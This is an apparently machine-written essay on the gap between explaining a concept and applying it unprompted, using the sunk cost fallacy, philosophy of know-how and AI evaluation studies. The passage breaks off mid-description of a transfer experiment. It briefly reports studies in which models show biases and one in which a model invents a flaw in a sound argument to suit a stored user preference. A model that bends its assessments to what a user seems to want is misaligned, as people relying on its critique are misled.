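# Explaining a Concept on Request and Applying It Unprompted: The Difference and Its Place in Judging AI

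## Explaining a concept, using it when told, and using it without being told

Knowing a concept can mean being able to explain it or being able to use it at the right moment. People who can do one can usually do the other, but not always. Someone may define an idea correctly and fail to act on it an hour later, or have great practical skill and be unable to put it into words. This difference is a problem for teachers, because exam questions mostly name the idea being tested, while students are taught the idea so that they will use it later without being prompted. AI systems that can explain almost any textbook concept have raised the same problem.

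The sunk cost fallacy is a convenient example because it is easy both to define and to commit. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back, and the fallacy is treating it as a reason to carry on. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe two friends with tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the contest winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go so that he doesn't waste the $12. That money is gone whether he goes or not, so he should weigh only the pleasure of the game against three hours in the snow.

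### Four levels of cueing

A cue is anything in a request that points to the knowledge needed. Four requests can test someone's grasp of the sunk cost fallacy, each with a weaker cue than the one before.

Level 1 asks for the concept itself: what is the sunk cost fallacy? A sentence or two will do.

A level 2 question names the concept and supplies a case. For example, a firm has spent nine million dollars on a product when a rival brings out a better and cheaper one, and the firm spends another million to finish its own. The person is asked whether this is the sunk cost fallacy. They must match the case to the definition, but they don't have to think of the concept themselves.

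A Level 3 problem requires the concept but doesn't name it. For example, someone who paid for a ticket is forty minutes into a bad film and asks whether to stay for the rest. Whoever answers has to recognize that the ticket price is irrelevant. The Los Angeles Times' *Do you think like an economist?* (2015) recommends keeping a mental balance sheet that separates past costs from future ones, and considering what else one could do with the evening.

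Most of Arkes and Blumer's experiments belong at level 3. In one, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. In the scenario, both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither could be refunded. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In another experiment, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last million dollars of an airline's research money to finish a plane when a rival already had a better one. When the airline had spent nothing so far, only 10 of 60 said they would put a million dollars into such a plane.

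At level 4, the problem appears inside another task. For example, someone asks for help polishing a budget memo, which argues that the department must finish a failing project because it has already spent four million dollars on it. The test is whether the flaw gets flagged even though nobody asked about the argument. Two US senators made a similar argument in November 1981, when they defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal project, on the ground that stopping would waste the money already invested. An aide who corrected the grammar of those speeches and made no comment would have failed at level 4, even if the aide could define the sunk cost fallacy well.

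The aide might also have seen the flaw and let it pass. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives and simply found the sunk cost argument the most persuasive. So success at level 4 takes noticing and inclination as well as competence. Noticing is recognising that an occasion calls for something one knows, and inclination is the tendency to act on what one has noticed and is able to do. Shari Tishman, an education researcher quoted in Time's *7 Ways to Think More Strategically*, illustrates inclination by distinguishing being able to play a tune if you sat down at a piano from actually playing. She adds that people can argue either side of an issue when someone leads them through it, but usually do not look at both sides on their own.

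### The three abilities, and some terms for AI

Explanation on request (level 1) is stating, defining or describing a concept because someone asked for it by name. Cued application (level 2) is applying a concept to a case after someone has said which concept to use. Unprompted application (levels 3 and 4) is using a concept where it is needed even though the request does not name it.

The same definitions work for machines, with a few extra terms. A language model is an AI system that first learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer requests and carry out tasks. The prompt is the text it receives, which includes the user's request and any standing instructions, documents or earlier messages. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*,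 developers of all the major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve reasoning. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in more than 100 fields.

### Why "unprompted" is a matter of degree

Every request contains some cues. The film question mentions the ticket, and people who get a questionnaire from a psychologist may suspect there is something to notice. An experimenter testing a language model can add or remove such hints one sentence at a time.

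Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on models in two versions, one with a prompt that named the experiment and one that presented the same task as routine. On sunk cost problems, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, showed practically no tendency to continue because of past spending in either version. The comparable human effect is about 35 percentage points. But Bose's stories also state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, a strong cue that puts the unnamed version at the easy end of level 3.

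Cues do not always help. Bose also tried the Asch experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but it did so in 83.3% of trials on the textbook version when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Bose leaves open why. The name may have led the model to draw on knowledge of how people behave in that experiment, which is the wrong knowledge for judging lines.

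A model may answer correctly and still lean slightly toward the error. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an investment problem from Arkes and Blumer, using both the original wording and an edited version. Jev declined to invest in all 2,000 responses. But with the original wording, the probability it assigned to investing rose from 1% to between 6% and 7% when the story included earlier spending.

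The rest of the prompt can also outweigh a cue. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. If the division it had backed earlier was doing badly, o4-mini gave that division $4.65 million on average, the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy. Then they cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. In this role, it gave the failing division 68.95% of the money on average, although, according to the paper, the prompt presented the executive as a leader confronting sunk costs. It is hard to say how much of this is a failure to apply the concept, because the executive's stock options depended on the failing division, which gave him a selfish reason to support it, and a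 faithful portrayal of a biased man will include his bias.

An experiment by Xiao and Yu (2026), *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, comes closer to level 4. It tested agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine. Xiao and Yu gave the agents a question and a record of ten earlier searches. In one version the searches followed a dead end, and in the other they were neutral and equally long. Nothing in the task mentioned past effort as an issue. Eight of nine models changed to a productive line of search less often after the dead end than after the neutral searches. The difference was 15 points for Claude Opus 5, 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

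It is doubtful that this is the sunk cost fallacy proper. Describing the same searches as someone else's had no detectable effect on the agents. Ownership did matter somewhat to the students in the airline problem, where 41 of 48 were willing to finish the plane when the company was their own, compared with 37 of 58 when it was not. A record full of dead-end searches may simply make an agent more likely to use the same words in its next search.

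The wording of a level 4 request matters just as much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) asked 12 models only to polish a paragraph of research writing, and none of them added qualifications that the text gave no grounds for. GPT models did add them when asked to check the claims. Restraint was right for those paragraphs, but it would be a failure with the budget memo, and the word "polish" directs a model's attention to details like commas rather than to the concept.

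*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) offers an exact criterion for scoring such a test. A request consists of a set of premises *P* and a question *Q*, and it is flawed if *P* contains at least one inaccuracy, inconsistency or contradiction. The model succeeds if some passage of its output identifies a specific flaw in *P* and explains it clearly. It fails if it only changes "we have already spent four million" to "given our investment to date", or only remarks that the case could be stronger.

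A fair level 4 test needs sound memos as well as flawed ones, though, because a reader who objects to every memo would pass a test with only flawed ones. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 commented on a sound business argument and asserted a flaw in none of ten runs. When its memory held a note left over from a student who had wanted brutal criticism, it asserted a flaw in all ten. It also called the argument's reasoning a straw man, although without the note it had praised the same reasoning for wisely rejecting a false choice. This is over-application, which means acting as if a rule or constraint applied when it does not.

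### Explaining without using, and using without explaining

A person may be able to explain a concept, use it, do both, or do neither. Thomas Edison could do both, if the story Arkes and Blumer retell is right. Most of the cost of his lamp factory was sunk, so raising output by 25% added only 2% to the cost of production. Against his associates' advice, he made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe at a profit, even though the price was below their full average cost.

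Arkes and Blumer also tested whether people who had learned the concept would use it. They gave the ski trip problem to 61 economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Twenty of them chose the more expensive trip that they expected to enjoy less, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. The lessons made no measurable difference, though nobody asked the economics students to define the concept, so some may have forgotten it. Psychologists use the term "inert knowledge" for what a person can produce when asked but does not use when it would help.

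In the reverse case, a person has a skill but cannot explain it, so a failed explanation is poor evidence of ignorance. Native speakers of English say "a big red car" and hear that "a red big car" is wrong, but few can state the rule. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar "inarticulate gap" in language models, whose command of a language, measured directly, exceeds what they show when answering questions about it. For the languages with the most training text, the gap in accuracy shrank from 0.228 to 0.038 as models grew. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a milder human version, the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a speaker cannot produce a word but can reject wrong candidates and guess its first letter.

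Other people can neither explain a concept nor apply it unprompted. One example is a diner who has never heard of sunk costs and forces down a bad beef stroganoff because it took so long to arrive.

### What the explanation-use gap is, and what it is not

The explanation-use gap is the difference between how well a person or system explains a concept and how well they use it. If *E* is the share of cases with a correct explanation and *U* the share with correct use, the simplest measure is *E* − *U*. This measure can mislead because *E* and *U* may be equal even when the correct explanations and the correct uses occur in different cases.

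*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on market games in which sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out only once in 135 judgments. In one of the five test conditions, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. Yet the paper also lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which makes sense if it is the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy but didn't carry it out. On that reading, with 27 cases per condition, GPT-5-mini got both right in three cases, only the description in four, only the action in four, and neither in sixteen. The two rates would then be equal even though description and action didn't match in eight cases.

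Three other failures look like a failure to apply a known concept. The first is not knowing a relevant fact. An adviser who tells a friend to sit through a film because the cinema refunds anyone who stays to the end is wrong about the refund policy, but may understand sunk costs well. *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks* (2025) distinguishes information a language model lacks from information it has stored but can't always access when needed. Asking for the fact directly can help tell the two apart. A model that advises walking to a nearby car wash will often state, when asked, that the car has to be there.

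Inventing a fact is a different fault. If a model adds a made-up revenue figure while polishing the budget memo, the error is called a hallucination. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But a model that never invented a figure could still polish the sunk cost argument without pointing out the fallacy.

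An analyst can also use the concept correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose the analyst sets the four million aside and compares the money still to be spent with the income still to come, but gets the subtraction wrong. The analyst may then recommend finishing the project, just as someone who had committed the fallacy would. The difference can be seen only in the working, so a test that scores only final answers will count some arithmetic errors as failures to apply the concept.

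Examiners who give marks for a good definition assume that the student can also use the idea. With people, this assumption is reasonable but can be wrong. A forum reply, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticizes researchers for taking it for granted that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haikus. It suggests that people have the same gap between explaining a concept and using it as large language models (LLMs), though perhaps a smaller one. How often the assumption holds could be quite different for a machine that learned to explain from an enormous body of other people's explanations.

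## Is being able to apply a concept part of understanding it?

A student might define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly but never recognize it outside the classroom. Some philosophers would say that she understands the concept but is bad at using it. Others would say that she doesn't fully understand it, because being able to use a concept is part of understanding it. If the second view is right, a good definition is at best a sign of understanding, in people or in machines. Those who hold this view must also say whether applying the concept when prompted is enough, or whether understanding it might also require thinking of it without help.

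### Having knowledge and using it

Plato distinguished possessing knowledge from using it in the *Theaetetus*, a dialogue in which Socrates and a young mathematician try to say what knowledge is. They are stuck on how anyone can be wrong about something he knows. Socrates proposes that possessing knowledge is different from having it. A man who has bought a cloak possesses it even when he isn't wearing it. Likewise, a man who keeps wild birds in an aviary possesses all of them, but he has none in his hand until he catches one. Socrates compares the mind to an aviary that is empty in childhood and gains a bird with each thing a person learns.

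So a person has to hunt for a piece of knowledge to acquire it, and again whenever he wants to use it. An arithmetician knows all the numbers but still has to search for the right one when he counts something. He may mistake eleven for twelve, like someone who catches a ringdove instead of a pigeon.

Socrates soon gives up this explanation of error. The man who catches the wrong bird is holding a piece of knowledge, so it is odd that he doesn't recognize it. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds might be pieces of ignorance. But then the man must be able to tell knowledge from ignorance, and if that takes more knowledge, he needs another aviary to keep it in, and so on. Kant and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle later built arguments on regresses of this kind.

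The distinction holds even though the theory fails. A man possesses a bird in his aviary even if he never catches it, so possession in Plato's sense requires no actual use, prompted or unprompted, and the student who never spots a sunk cost outside the classroom still possesses the concept.

Aristotle used a similar distinction to explain how people can do what they know they shouldn't. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that we say someone "knows" something both when he is using the knowledge and when he has it but isn't using it. Acting against one's knowledge would be strange, he argues, only if one were using it at that moment.

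People often fail to apply a general rule because they are missing the particular fact that connects it to the case. Someone may know that dry food is good for all humans, that he is human, and that a certain kind of food is dry, but not know, or not have in mind, that the food in front of him is of that kind. Similarly, someone at a bad film may know that past costs shouldn't count but not think of his ticket as a past cost.

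Aristotle also describes people who have knowledge in a weaker sense. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in a way and lacks it in a way, and strong desire or anger can put people in a similar condition. They can still say the right words, but this doesn't prove that they fully have the knowledge. A drunk can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't know yet. Aristotle says that knowledge must become part of a person, "and that takes time".

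The drunk and the beginner may recite equally well, but the drunk will be able to use his knowledge again once he is sober, while the beginner never had it. Aristotle therefore doesn't require people to use their knowledge at every moment in order to have it, but he doesn't accept fluent speech as proof that they have it. A reminder might not help his weak-willed man, whose problem is inclination as much as noticing. The man believes he shouldn't eat sweets, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant, and his appetite moves him toward the one in front of him. If a friend reminded him of the rule, he could agree and keep eating.

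### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant explains why a teacher cannot replace the ability to apply rules by adding more rules. He calls this ability judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes his definition, "the capacity to subsume under rules", which means telling whether something falls under a given rule. Suppose a student knows a rule but can't tell which cases it covers, and the teacher writes instructions for applying it. Those instructions are general too, so the student needs judgment to apply them, and the same would be true of any further instructions.

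Kant concludes that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it from precepts. A doctor may know excellent rules of pathology and still misapply them to a patient, either because he lacks the talent for judgment or because he has seen too few cases. Kant adds that a doctor who lacks this talent need not lack understanding. His separation of application from understanding is partly a matter of terminology, because he uses "understanding" for the faculty that supplies rules and "judgment" for the one that applies them.

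His definition also mentions a *given* rule, so judgment in this sense is cued application. But nobody tells the doctor which rule applies to a patient. In the later *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant distinguishes judgment that starts from a general concept from judgment that starts from a particular case and has to find the concept. The second kind is closer to unprompted application, but Kant was thinking mainly of the search for concepts that nobody has yet, not of people who fail to recall one they learned last year.

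Lewis Carroll, who taught logic as well as writing *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made a story out of a similar regress. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write C in a notebook and agrees to it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later they are still adding premises of this kind.

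Accepting a rule as one more truth is different from reasoning in accordance with it. The Tortoise hasn't forgotten any of the rules he needs, since they are all in the notebook in front of him. He fails at cued application even with the strongest cues anyone could give.

Ryle thought that philosophers had missed this difference for centuries. In Ryle (1945), *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Tortoise becomes a dull pupil who recites each new premise but cannot see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought it a mistake to suppose that knowing how to reason consists in knowing that certain statements are true. He blamed this mistake on what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that people act intelligently only by first considering how to act and then carrying out the plan. If that were true, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook.

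Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, calls the following argument the crucial objection to the legend. With its steps written out, it runs:

1. A person acts intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about how to act. (This is the legend.)
2. Considering a proposition is itself something a person does, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering would not make the action that follows intelligent, so the considering has to be intelligent.
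4. By premise 1, the considering is intelligent only if the person first considered how to consider, and did that intelligently too. The same holds for each earlier act, without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before acting, so if premise 1 were true, nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently. Premise 1 is therefore false.

Ryle imagines a hero who thinks of a moral maxim before swimming out to save a drowning man. Thousands of maxims are irrelevant to his situation, and it would be silly for him to think of a cooking recipe, so he needs good sense to think of the right maxim. He also needs good sense to apply it, because a general statement can't mention every detail of the river and the man.

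In Ryle's example, a good chess player teaches a bad one every tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player learns to recite them all on demand but may still play badly. He is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he happens to think of it, he may not see that it fits or how to follow it. Not thinking of the maxim is a failure of unprompted application, and a hint might fix it. If he can't follow the maxim once he has thought of it, a hint won't help, because he also fails at cued application.

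A defender of the legend could say that the bad player has only memorized the maxims and doesn't really know them, or that good players know them implicitly, without putting them into words. Ryle replies that neither answer explains skill, because a person could have any amount of implicit knowledge and still be a fool at using it.

Ryle wants people to be able to use knowledge "when required", even without a cue. He imagines a man who has memorized a table of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. Someone tells the man how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, but he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Nobody has told him which entry to use. Ryle would say that he has the "museum-possession" of the fact but not the "workshop-possession".

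### Using knowledge without stopping to consider it

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a provocative 2001 article revived the debate. In that article, *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, summarizes their account with the example of Hannah, who can ride a bicycle. She knows that a certain way of moving is a way for her to ride, and she knows this under what Stanley and Williamson call a practical mode of presentation. The phrase is meant to distinguish her from someone who has learned about cycling only from books.

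Ryle's regress argument seems to threaten the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Noë (2005), in *Against Intellectualism*, quotes the version that defenders of this view set out to answer. Its premises are that anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it, and that anyone who uses knowledge of a truth has to contemplate that truth. Contemplating is itself something people do, so on this view each act of contemplation would require another.

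Stanley and Williamson deny the premise about contemplation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, which they quote again in *Skill* (2017). When Ginet leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, he uses his knowledge that there is a door there and that it opens this way, but he does so automatically, without formulating either thought.

One could save the premise by stretching the word "contemplate" to cover anything that happens when stored knowledge influences behaviour, but this would stop the regress at once. Contemplating would then be something that happens in people, like digestion, which requires no know-how.

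This reply weakens Ryle's argument less than it seems to. Ryle was attacking premise 1 above, the claim that intelligent action needs a separate act of considering beforehand, and Stanley and Williamson reject that claim too. They disagree with him over whether knowledge of truths guides the chess player and the chef at all, and the regress alone can't settle that.

Noë objected that people might contemplate the relevant truth intentionally but unconsciously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Yuri Cath replied that it is unclear why anyone should think this happens every time people use what they know. Löwenstein, though an opponent of Stanley and Williamson, accepts in *Know-How and Propositional Knowledge* that people often apply a truth to a case automatically, and that no plausible theory will require a separate mental act each time. For Löwenstein,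 the issue is what it means to apply a truth *intelligently*.

Julia Tanney pursues that point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Even if stored knowledge produces the right behaviour without deliberation, it still has to be the right knowledge, and the person has to apply it properly. Tanney argues that calling the process automatic does nothing to explain its success. A cognitive scientist could answer that an explanation of intelligence should end with a mechanism that has no intelligence of its own. Tanney anticipates this reply and doubts that such a mechanism would still be a case of thinking, which, unlike digestion, people do well or badly.

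Bzdak raises a different problem with the case of an amnesic patient who acquired know-how but no new factual knowledge. If that description is correct, the patient's skill cannot consist in knowing a new fact.

Ginet's door example is good evidence that people can use knowledge without stopping to consider it, but weaker evidence about how they come to use the relevant knowledge. Someone leaving a room can see the door and has opened hundreds like it, whereas nothing in a dull film looks like a sunk cost. It is for psychologists to explain why the idea occurs to one viewer and not another, and they have measured how often people notice such things. Stanley and Williamson can accept whatever explanation psychologists find, because they don't make unprompted application a condition of knowing how. They say that the practical mode of presentation involves complex dispositions, but not that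 these dispositions must work without a cue.

### Going on, and knowing why

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes one person writing down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second tries to find the rule. Suddenly the second person says, "Now I can go on!" The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just think "That's easy" and write 41. Wittgenstein argues that the second person's understanding cannot be any of these experiences, since the formula might occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. The surrounding circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used formulas like this before, justify him in saying "Now I can go on."

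Wittgenstein treats understanding as closely related to being able to do something, but he doesn't say that one correct performance is enough for understanding or that one failure always rules it out. A man who says he can go on and then gets stuck may have been wrong, or something may have interrupted him. In another example, a pupil adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, believing he is doing the same as before. The teacher could offer an interpretation of the rule, but the pupil could misinterpret that too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp by what they do.

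According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle's attack on the legend shares this concern to give rules their proper, "non-exalted" place. But neither of Wittgenstein's number examples reaches level 4, where the need for a concept appears inside another task. The pupil knows which rule to follow, and the man watching the series knows there is a rule to find, though he has to find it himself.

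Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), gives a more detailed list of what someone must be able to do. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. To understand why *p*, a person must be able, in the right circumstances, to do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*
- explain in their own words why *p*
- conclude that *p* from the information that *q*
- give *q* as the reason when told that *p*
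- draw the corresponding conclusion *p*′ in a similar case, from the information that *q*′
- give *q*′ as the reason in that case

For example, *p* might be that the price of the ticket is no reason to sit through a bad film, and *q* that the money is gone either way. The similar case might be whether to finish a half-built canal. Hills includes similar cases because a person can learn both *p* and *q* from someone reliable without understanding the connection between them. A child who has been told why the ticket price doesn't matter may know the reason and still be unable to apply it to the canal.

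On this account, both explanation and application are part of understanding. A person must be able to handle the canal case even if nobody uses the words "sunk cost", so the requirements extend to level 3. But each of the six abilities starts from information somebody supplies or a question somebody asks, so a person who never raises the question of sunk costs on their own can still have all six.

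### Hard cases

A tennis coach whose knees have given out can still teach a shot she can no longer play. Stanley and Williamson give a similar example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt but can't do it herself. Ryle agrees that someone can teach a skill without performing it well. A man might know the principles of driving well enough to teach them and still drive stupidly, because giving good advice depends on other abilities, including expressing oneself.

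The retired coach counts against the view that understanding a stroke means being able to play it, but she poses little difficulty for the view that understanding requires unprompted application. She has lost the strength to play the stroke, yet when she watches a match she notices, without being asked, that her player is standing too far back, and she knows why it matters. A healthy coach who could lecture on the stroke but never saw the fault until a colleague pointed it out would understand the stroke less well than she does.

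Conversely, an expert may be able to do something well without being able to explain how. Ryle gives the example of a wit who makes good jokes and recognizes bad ones but can't give a recipe for them. Ryle considers this fully intelligent. By Hills's standard, someone who can't explain why a joke is funny doesn't understand why it is funny. Ryle and Hills can both be right, because making a joke well and understanding why it works are different achievements.

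Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote of people like the wit that "we can know more than we can tell". Researchers call knowledge that people can't put into words tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could put experts' tacit knowledge into words. They studied how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. They asked it to extract the experts' thinking, and it produced its own guide.

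The researchers then had 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring reply to children's mistakes, with one of several guides or with none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below, and with the guide GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, they did about as well as the experts.

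Most of this advantage was in tone. Novices using GPT-4o's guide wrote more caring replies than those using the interview guide, but not measurably more useful ones. One of the eight steps in GPT-4o's guide was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is an easy instruction to follow. In the interview guide, encouraging the student was only one of ten strategies to choose from. The four experts may have known that encouragement matters, and the people who summarized their interviews may have underemphasized it. So the result is only modest evidence that the experts couldn't describe their own skill.

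GPT-4o's scoring was reasonable but not perfect. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The method also needs a capable model. When Cho and colleagues tried Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, its guides did not improve its replies.

In another part of the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies to the children itself, once with only an instruction to imagine being an expert maths teacher and once with a guide it had written without seeing any of the conversations. The guide raised its score by 0.43 points. GPT-4o could therefore describe good tutoring on request, but it followed its own advice better when the advice was in the prompt.

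The last case is a student who applies a rule correctly in every exam and nowhere else. Plato would say that he possesses the knowledge, and he meets Hills's conditions if he can also explain the rule and handle new examples. Ryle would object that the student can't use it when required. An exam also provides cues beyond the questions themselves. In an economics exam, a student who reads about a half-finished factory already knows that the answer comes from economics, and probably from last month's lectures.

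The student shouldn't have to notice every occasion for the rule to count as understanding it. Economists sometimes sit through bad films because they've paid for the tickets, and they still understand sunk costs. But if someone never thought of the idea without a cue, it would be no use to them in daily life. A sensible requirement is that someone who understands a concept should think of it reasonably often when it matters, and more often the better they understand it. This makes understanding a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which the exam-room student passes. It also suggests that he needs practice at spotting cases rather than another explanation of the rule.

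### What would count as understanding in a machine

The same disagreements have carried over to AI. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort the current positions without endorsing one. They ask which of two imaginary systems understands falling objects better. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements, and the other calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air resistance, so on one test the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula only 76%.

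On ability-based accounts, understanding is performance or a pattern of behaviour. Chen and colleagues trace this position partly to Wittgenstein's followers, who took his idea that meaning is use and applied it to understanding. Researchers who hold this position can count success on new cases as the ability that matters, so they need not favour the table. If the test includes a time that isn't in the table, the look-up system fails and the formula still works.

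It is hard to tell which ability a set of answers reveals. A system that correctly predicts how objects fall in a vacuum may understand falling in general, or only falling in a vacuum. Its score can also be too high because developers trained it toward a familiar test, or too low because the test conditions hid what it could do. An examiner who infers understanding from a few key questions faces the same problem.

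On model-based accounts, understanding depends on a system's internals, such as whether it has a representation with the right structure. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity, which counts in favour of understanding on this view. Another system learned from taxi journeys and predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, so its good predictions would not be enough for understanding on this view.

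The drawback is that someone can have a correct representation without being able to use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies the law. Most people would hesitate to say that he understands it. He resembles Ryle's chess player, who can recite maxims but not apply them, except that his knowledge is encoded in his brain rather than recited. Partly for this reason, some philosophers hold hybrid views, which require both a suitable representation and the ability to use it.

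Some philosophers think understanding also requires something unrelated to use, such as having acquired the representation or ability through the right kind of contact with the world, or having experiences. On a view that requires experiences, a machine that had never felt grief could not fully understand a grieving person, however well it advised one.

Ability-based and model-based accounts both allow for degrees of understanding. On an ability-based account, understanding is deeper when the system succeeds in a wider range of situations, including unfamiliar ones and questions about what would have happened under different conditions. On a model-based account, it is deeper when the principles in the system's internal representation are more basic. Newton's laws of motion are deeper in this sense than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's follow from Newton's.

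An ability-based account of understanding may or may not require a machine to apply a concept without a cue, depending on which abilities it includes. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) leaves that choice to the judge. It describes a subject's understanding of something by a set of pairs, each consisting of inputs the judge considers relevant and the output the subject produces from them. For the fact that the sky is blue, an obvious input is the question of why it is blue. A more demanding judge might include the remark "I want to see the blue sky of the moon" and check whether the subject realizes, without being asked, that this is impossible.

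Zhang and colleagues also describe Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognizing safe driving but has an excellent driving record with the help of prompts from his car's safety system. They say that his way of understanding safe driving depends on a particular aid, and that people overlook how common this is. Someone may know a multiplication table by heart, work it out by a method, or read it from notes, and these are different ways of understanding it. A language model that avoids the sunk cost fallacy only after the prompt warns about past spending depends on an aid in the same way as Bob.

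## How often people use what they know without a hint

People often need hints too. To measure how much they depend on them, psychologists teach someone an idea, set a problem that the idea would solve, and see whether the person uses it without being reminded. This tests transfer, which means using something learned in one setting in a different one. In the best-known experiments, fewer than half of the people who had just memorized the solution to one problem used it on a similar problem without a hint, although most could after a one-sentence hint.

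### The general and the doctor

These experiments use a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour and must destroy it with rays instead. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The task is to find a way for the doctor to destroy the tumour without harming the healthy tissue.

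One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that only the spot where they meet gets a destructive dose. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects gave this answer, and both needed prompting. People tend not to realise that a doctor could divide a ray.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether a story about a different subject could suggest the answer to a problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress that has roads running out from it in many directions. He needs his whole army to take it, but the enemy has laid mines on the roads that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

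The story helped a great deal when students knew they should use it. Ten students read it aloud, and the experimenter asked them to apply it to the doctor's problem. All ten found the converging-rays solution, three of them after a further prompt, while none of ten students without a story did. In a written version, where no experimenter could steer the students, 76% of 47 students with the story found at least part of the solution, compared with 8% of 50 without it.

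In the next experiment, Gick and Holyoak disguised the story as part of a memory test. Students studied three stories and wrote each one down from memory. The other two stories, about wine merchants crossing a river and twins cheating in a race, had nothing to do with converging forces. After a short break, everyone got the doctor's problem. Gick and Holyoak told twelve of the students that one of the stories might give them a hint.

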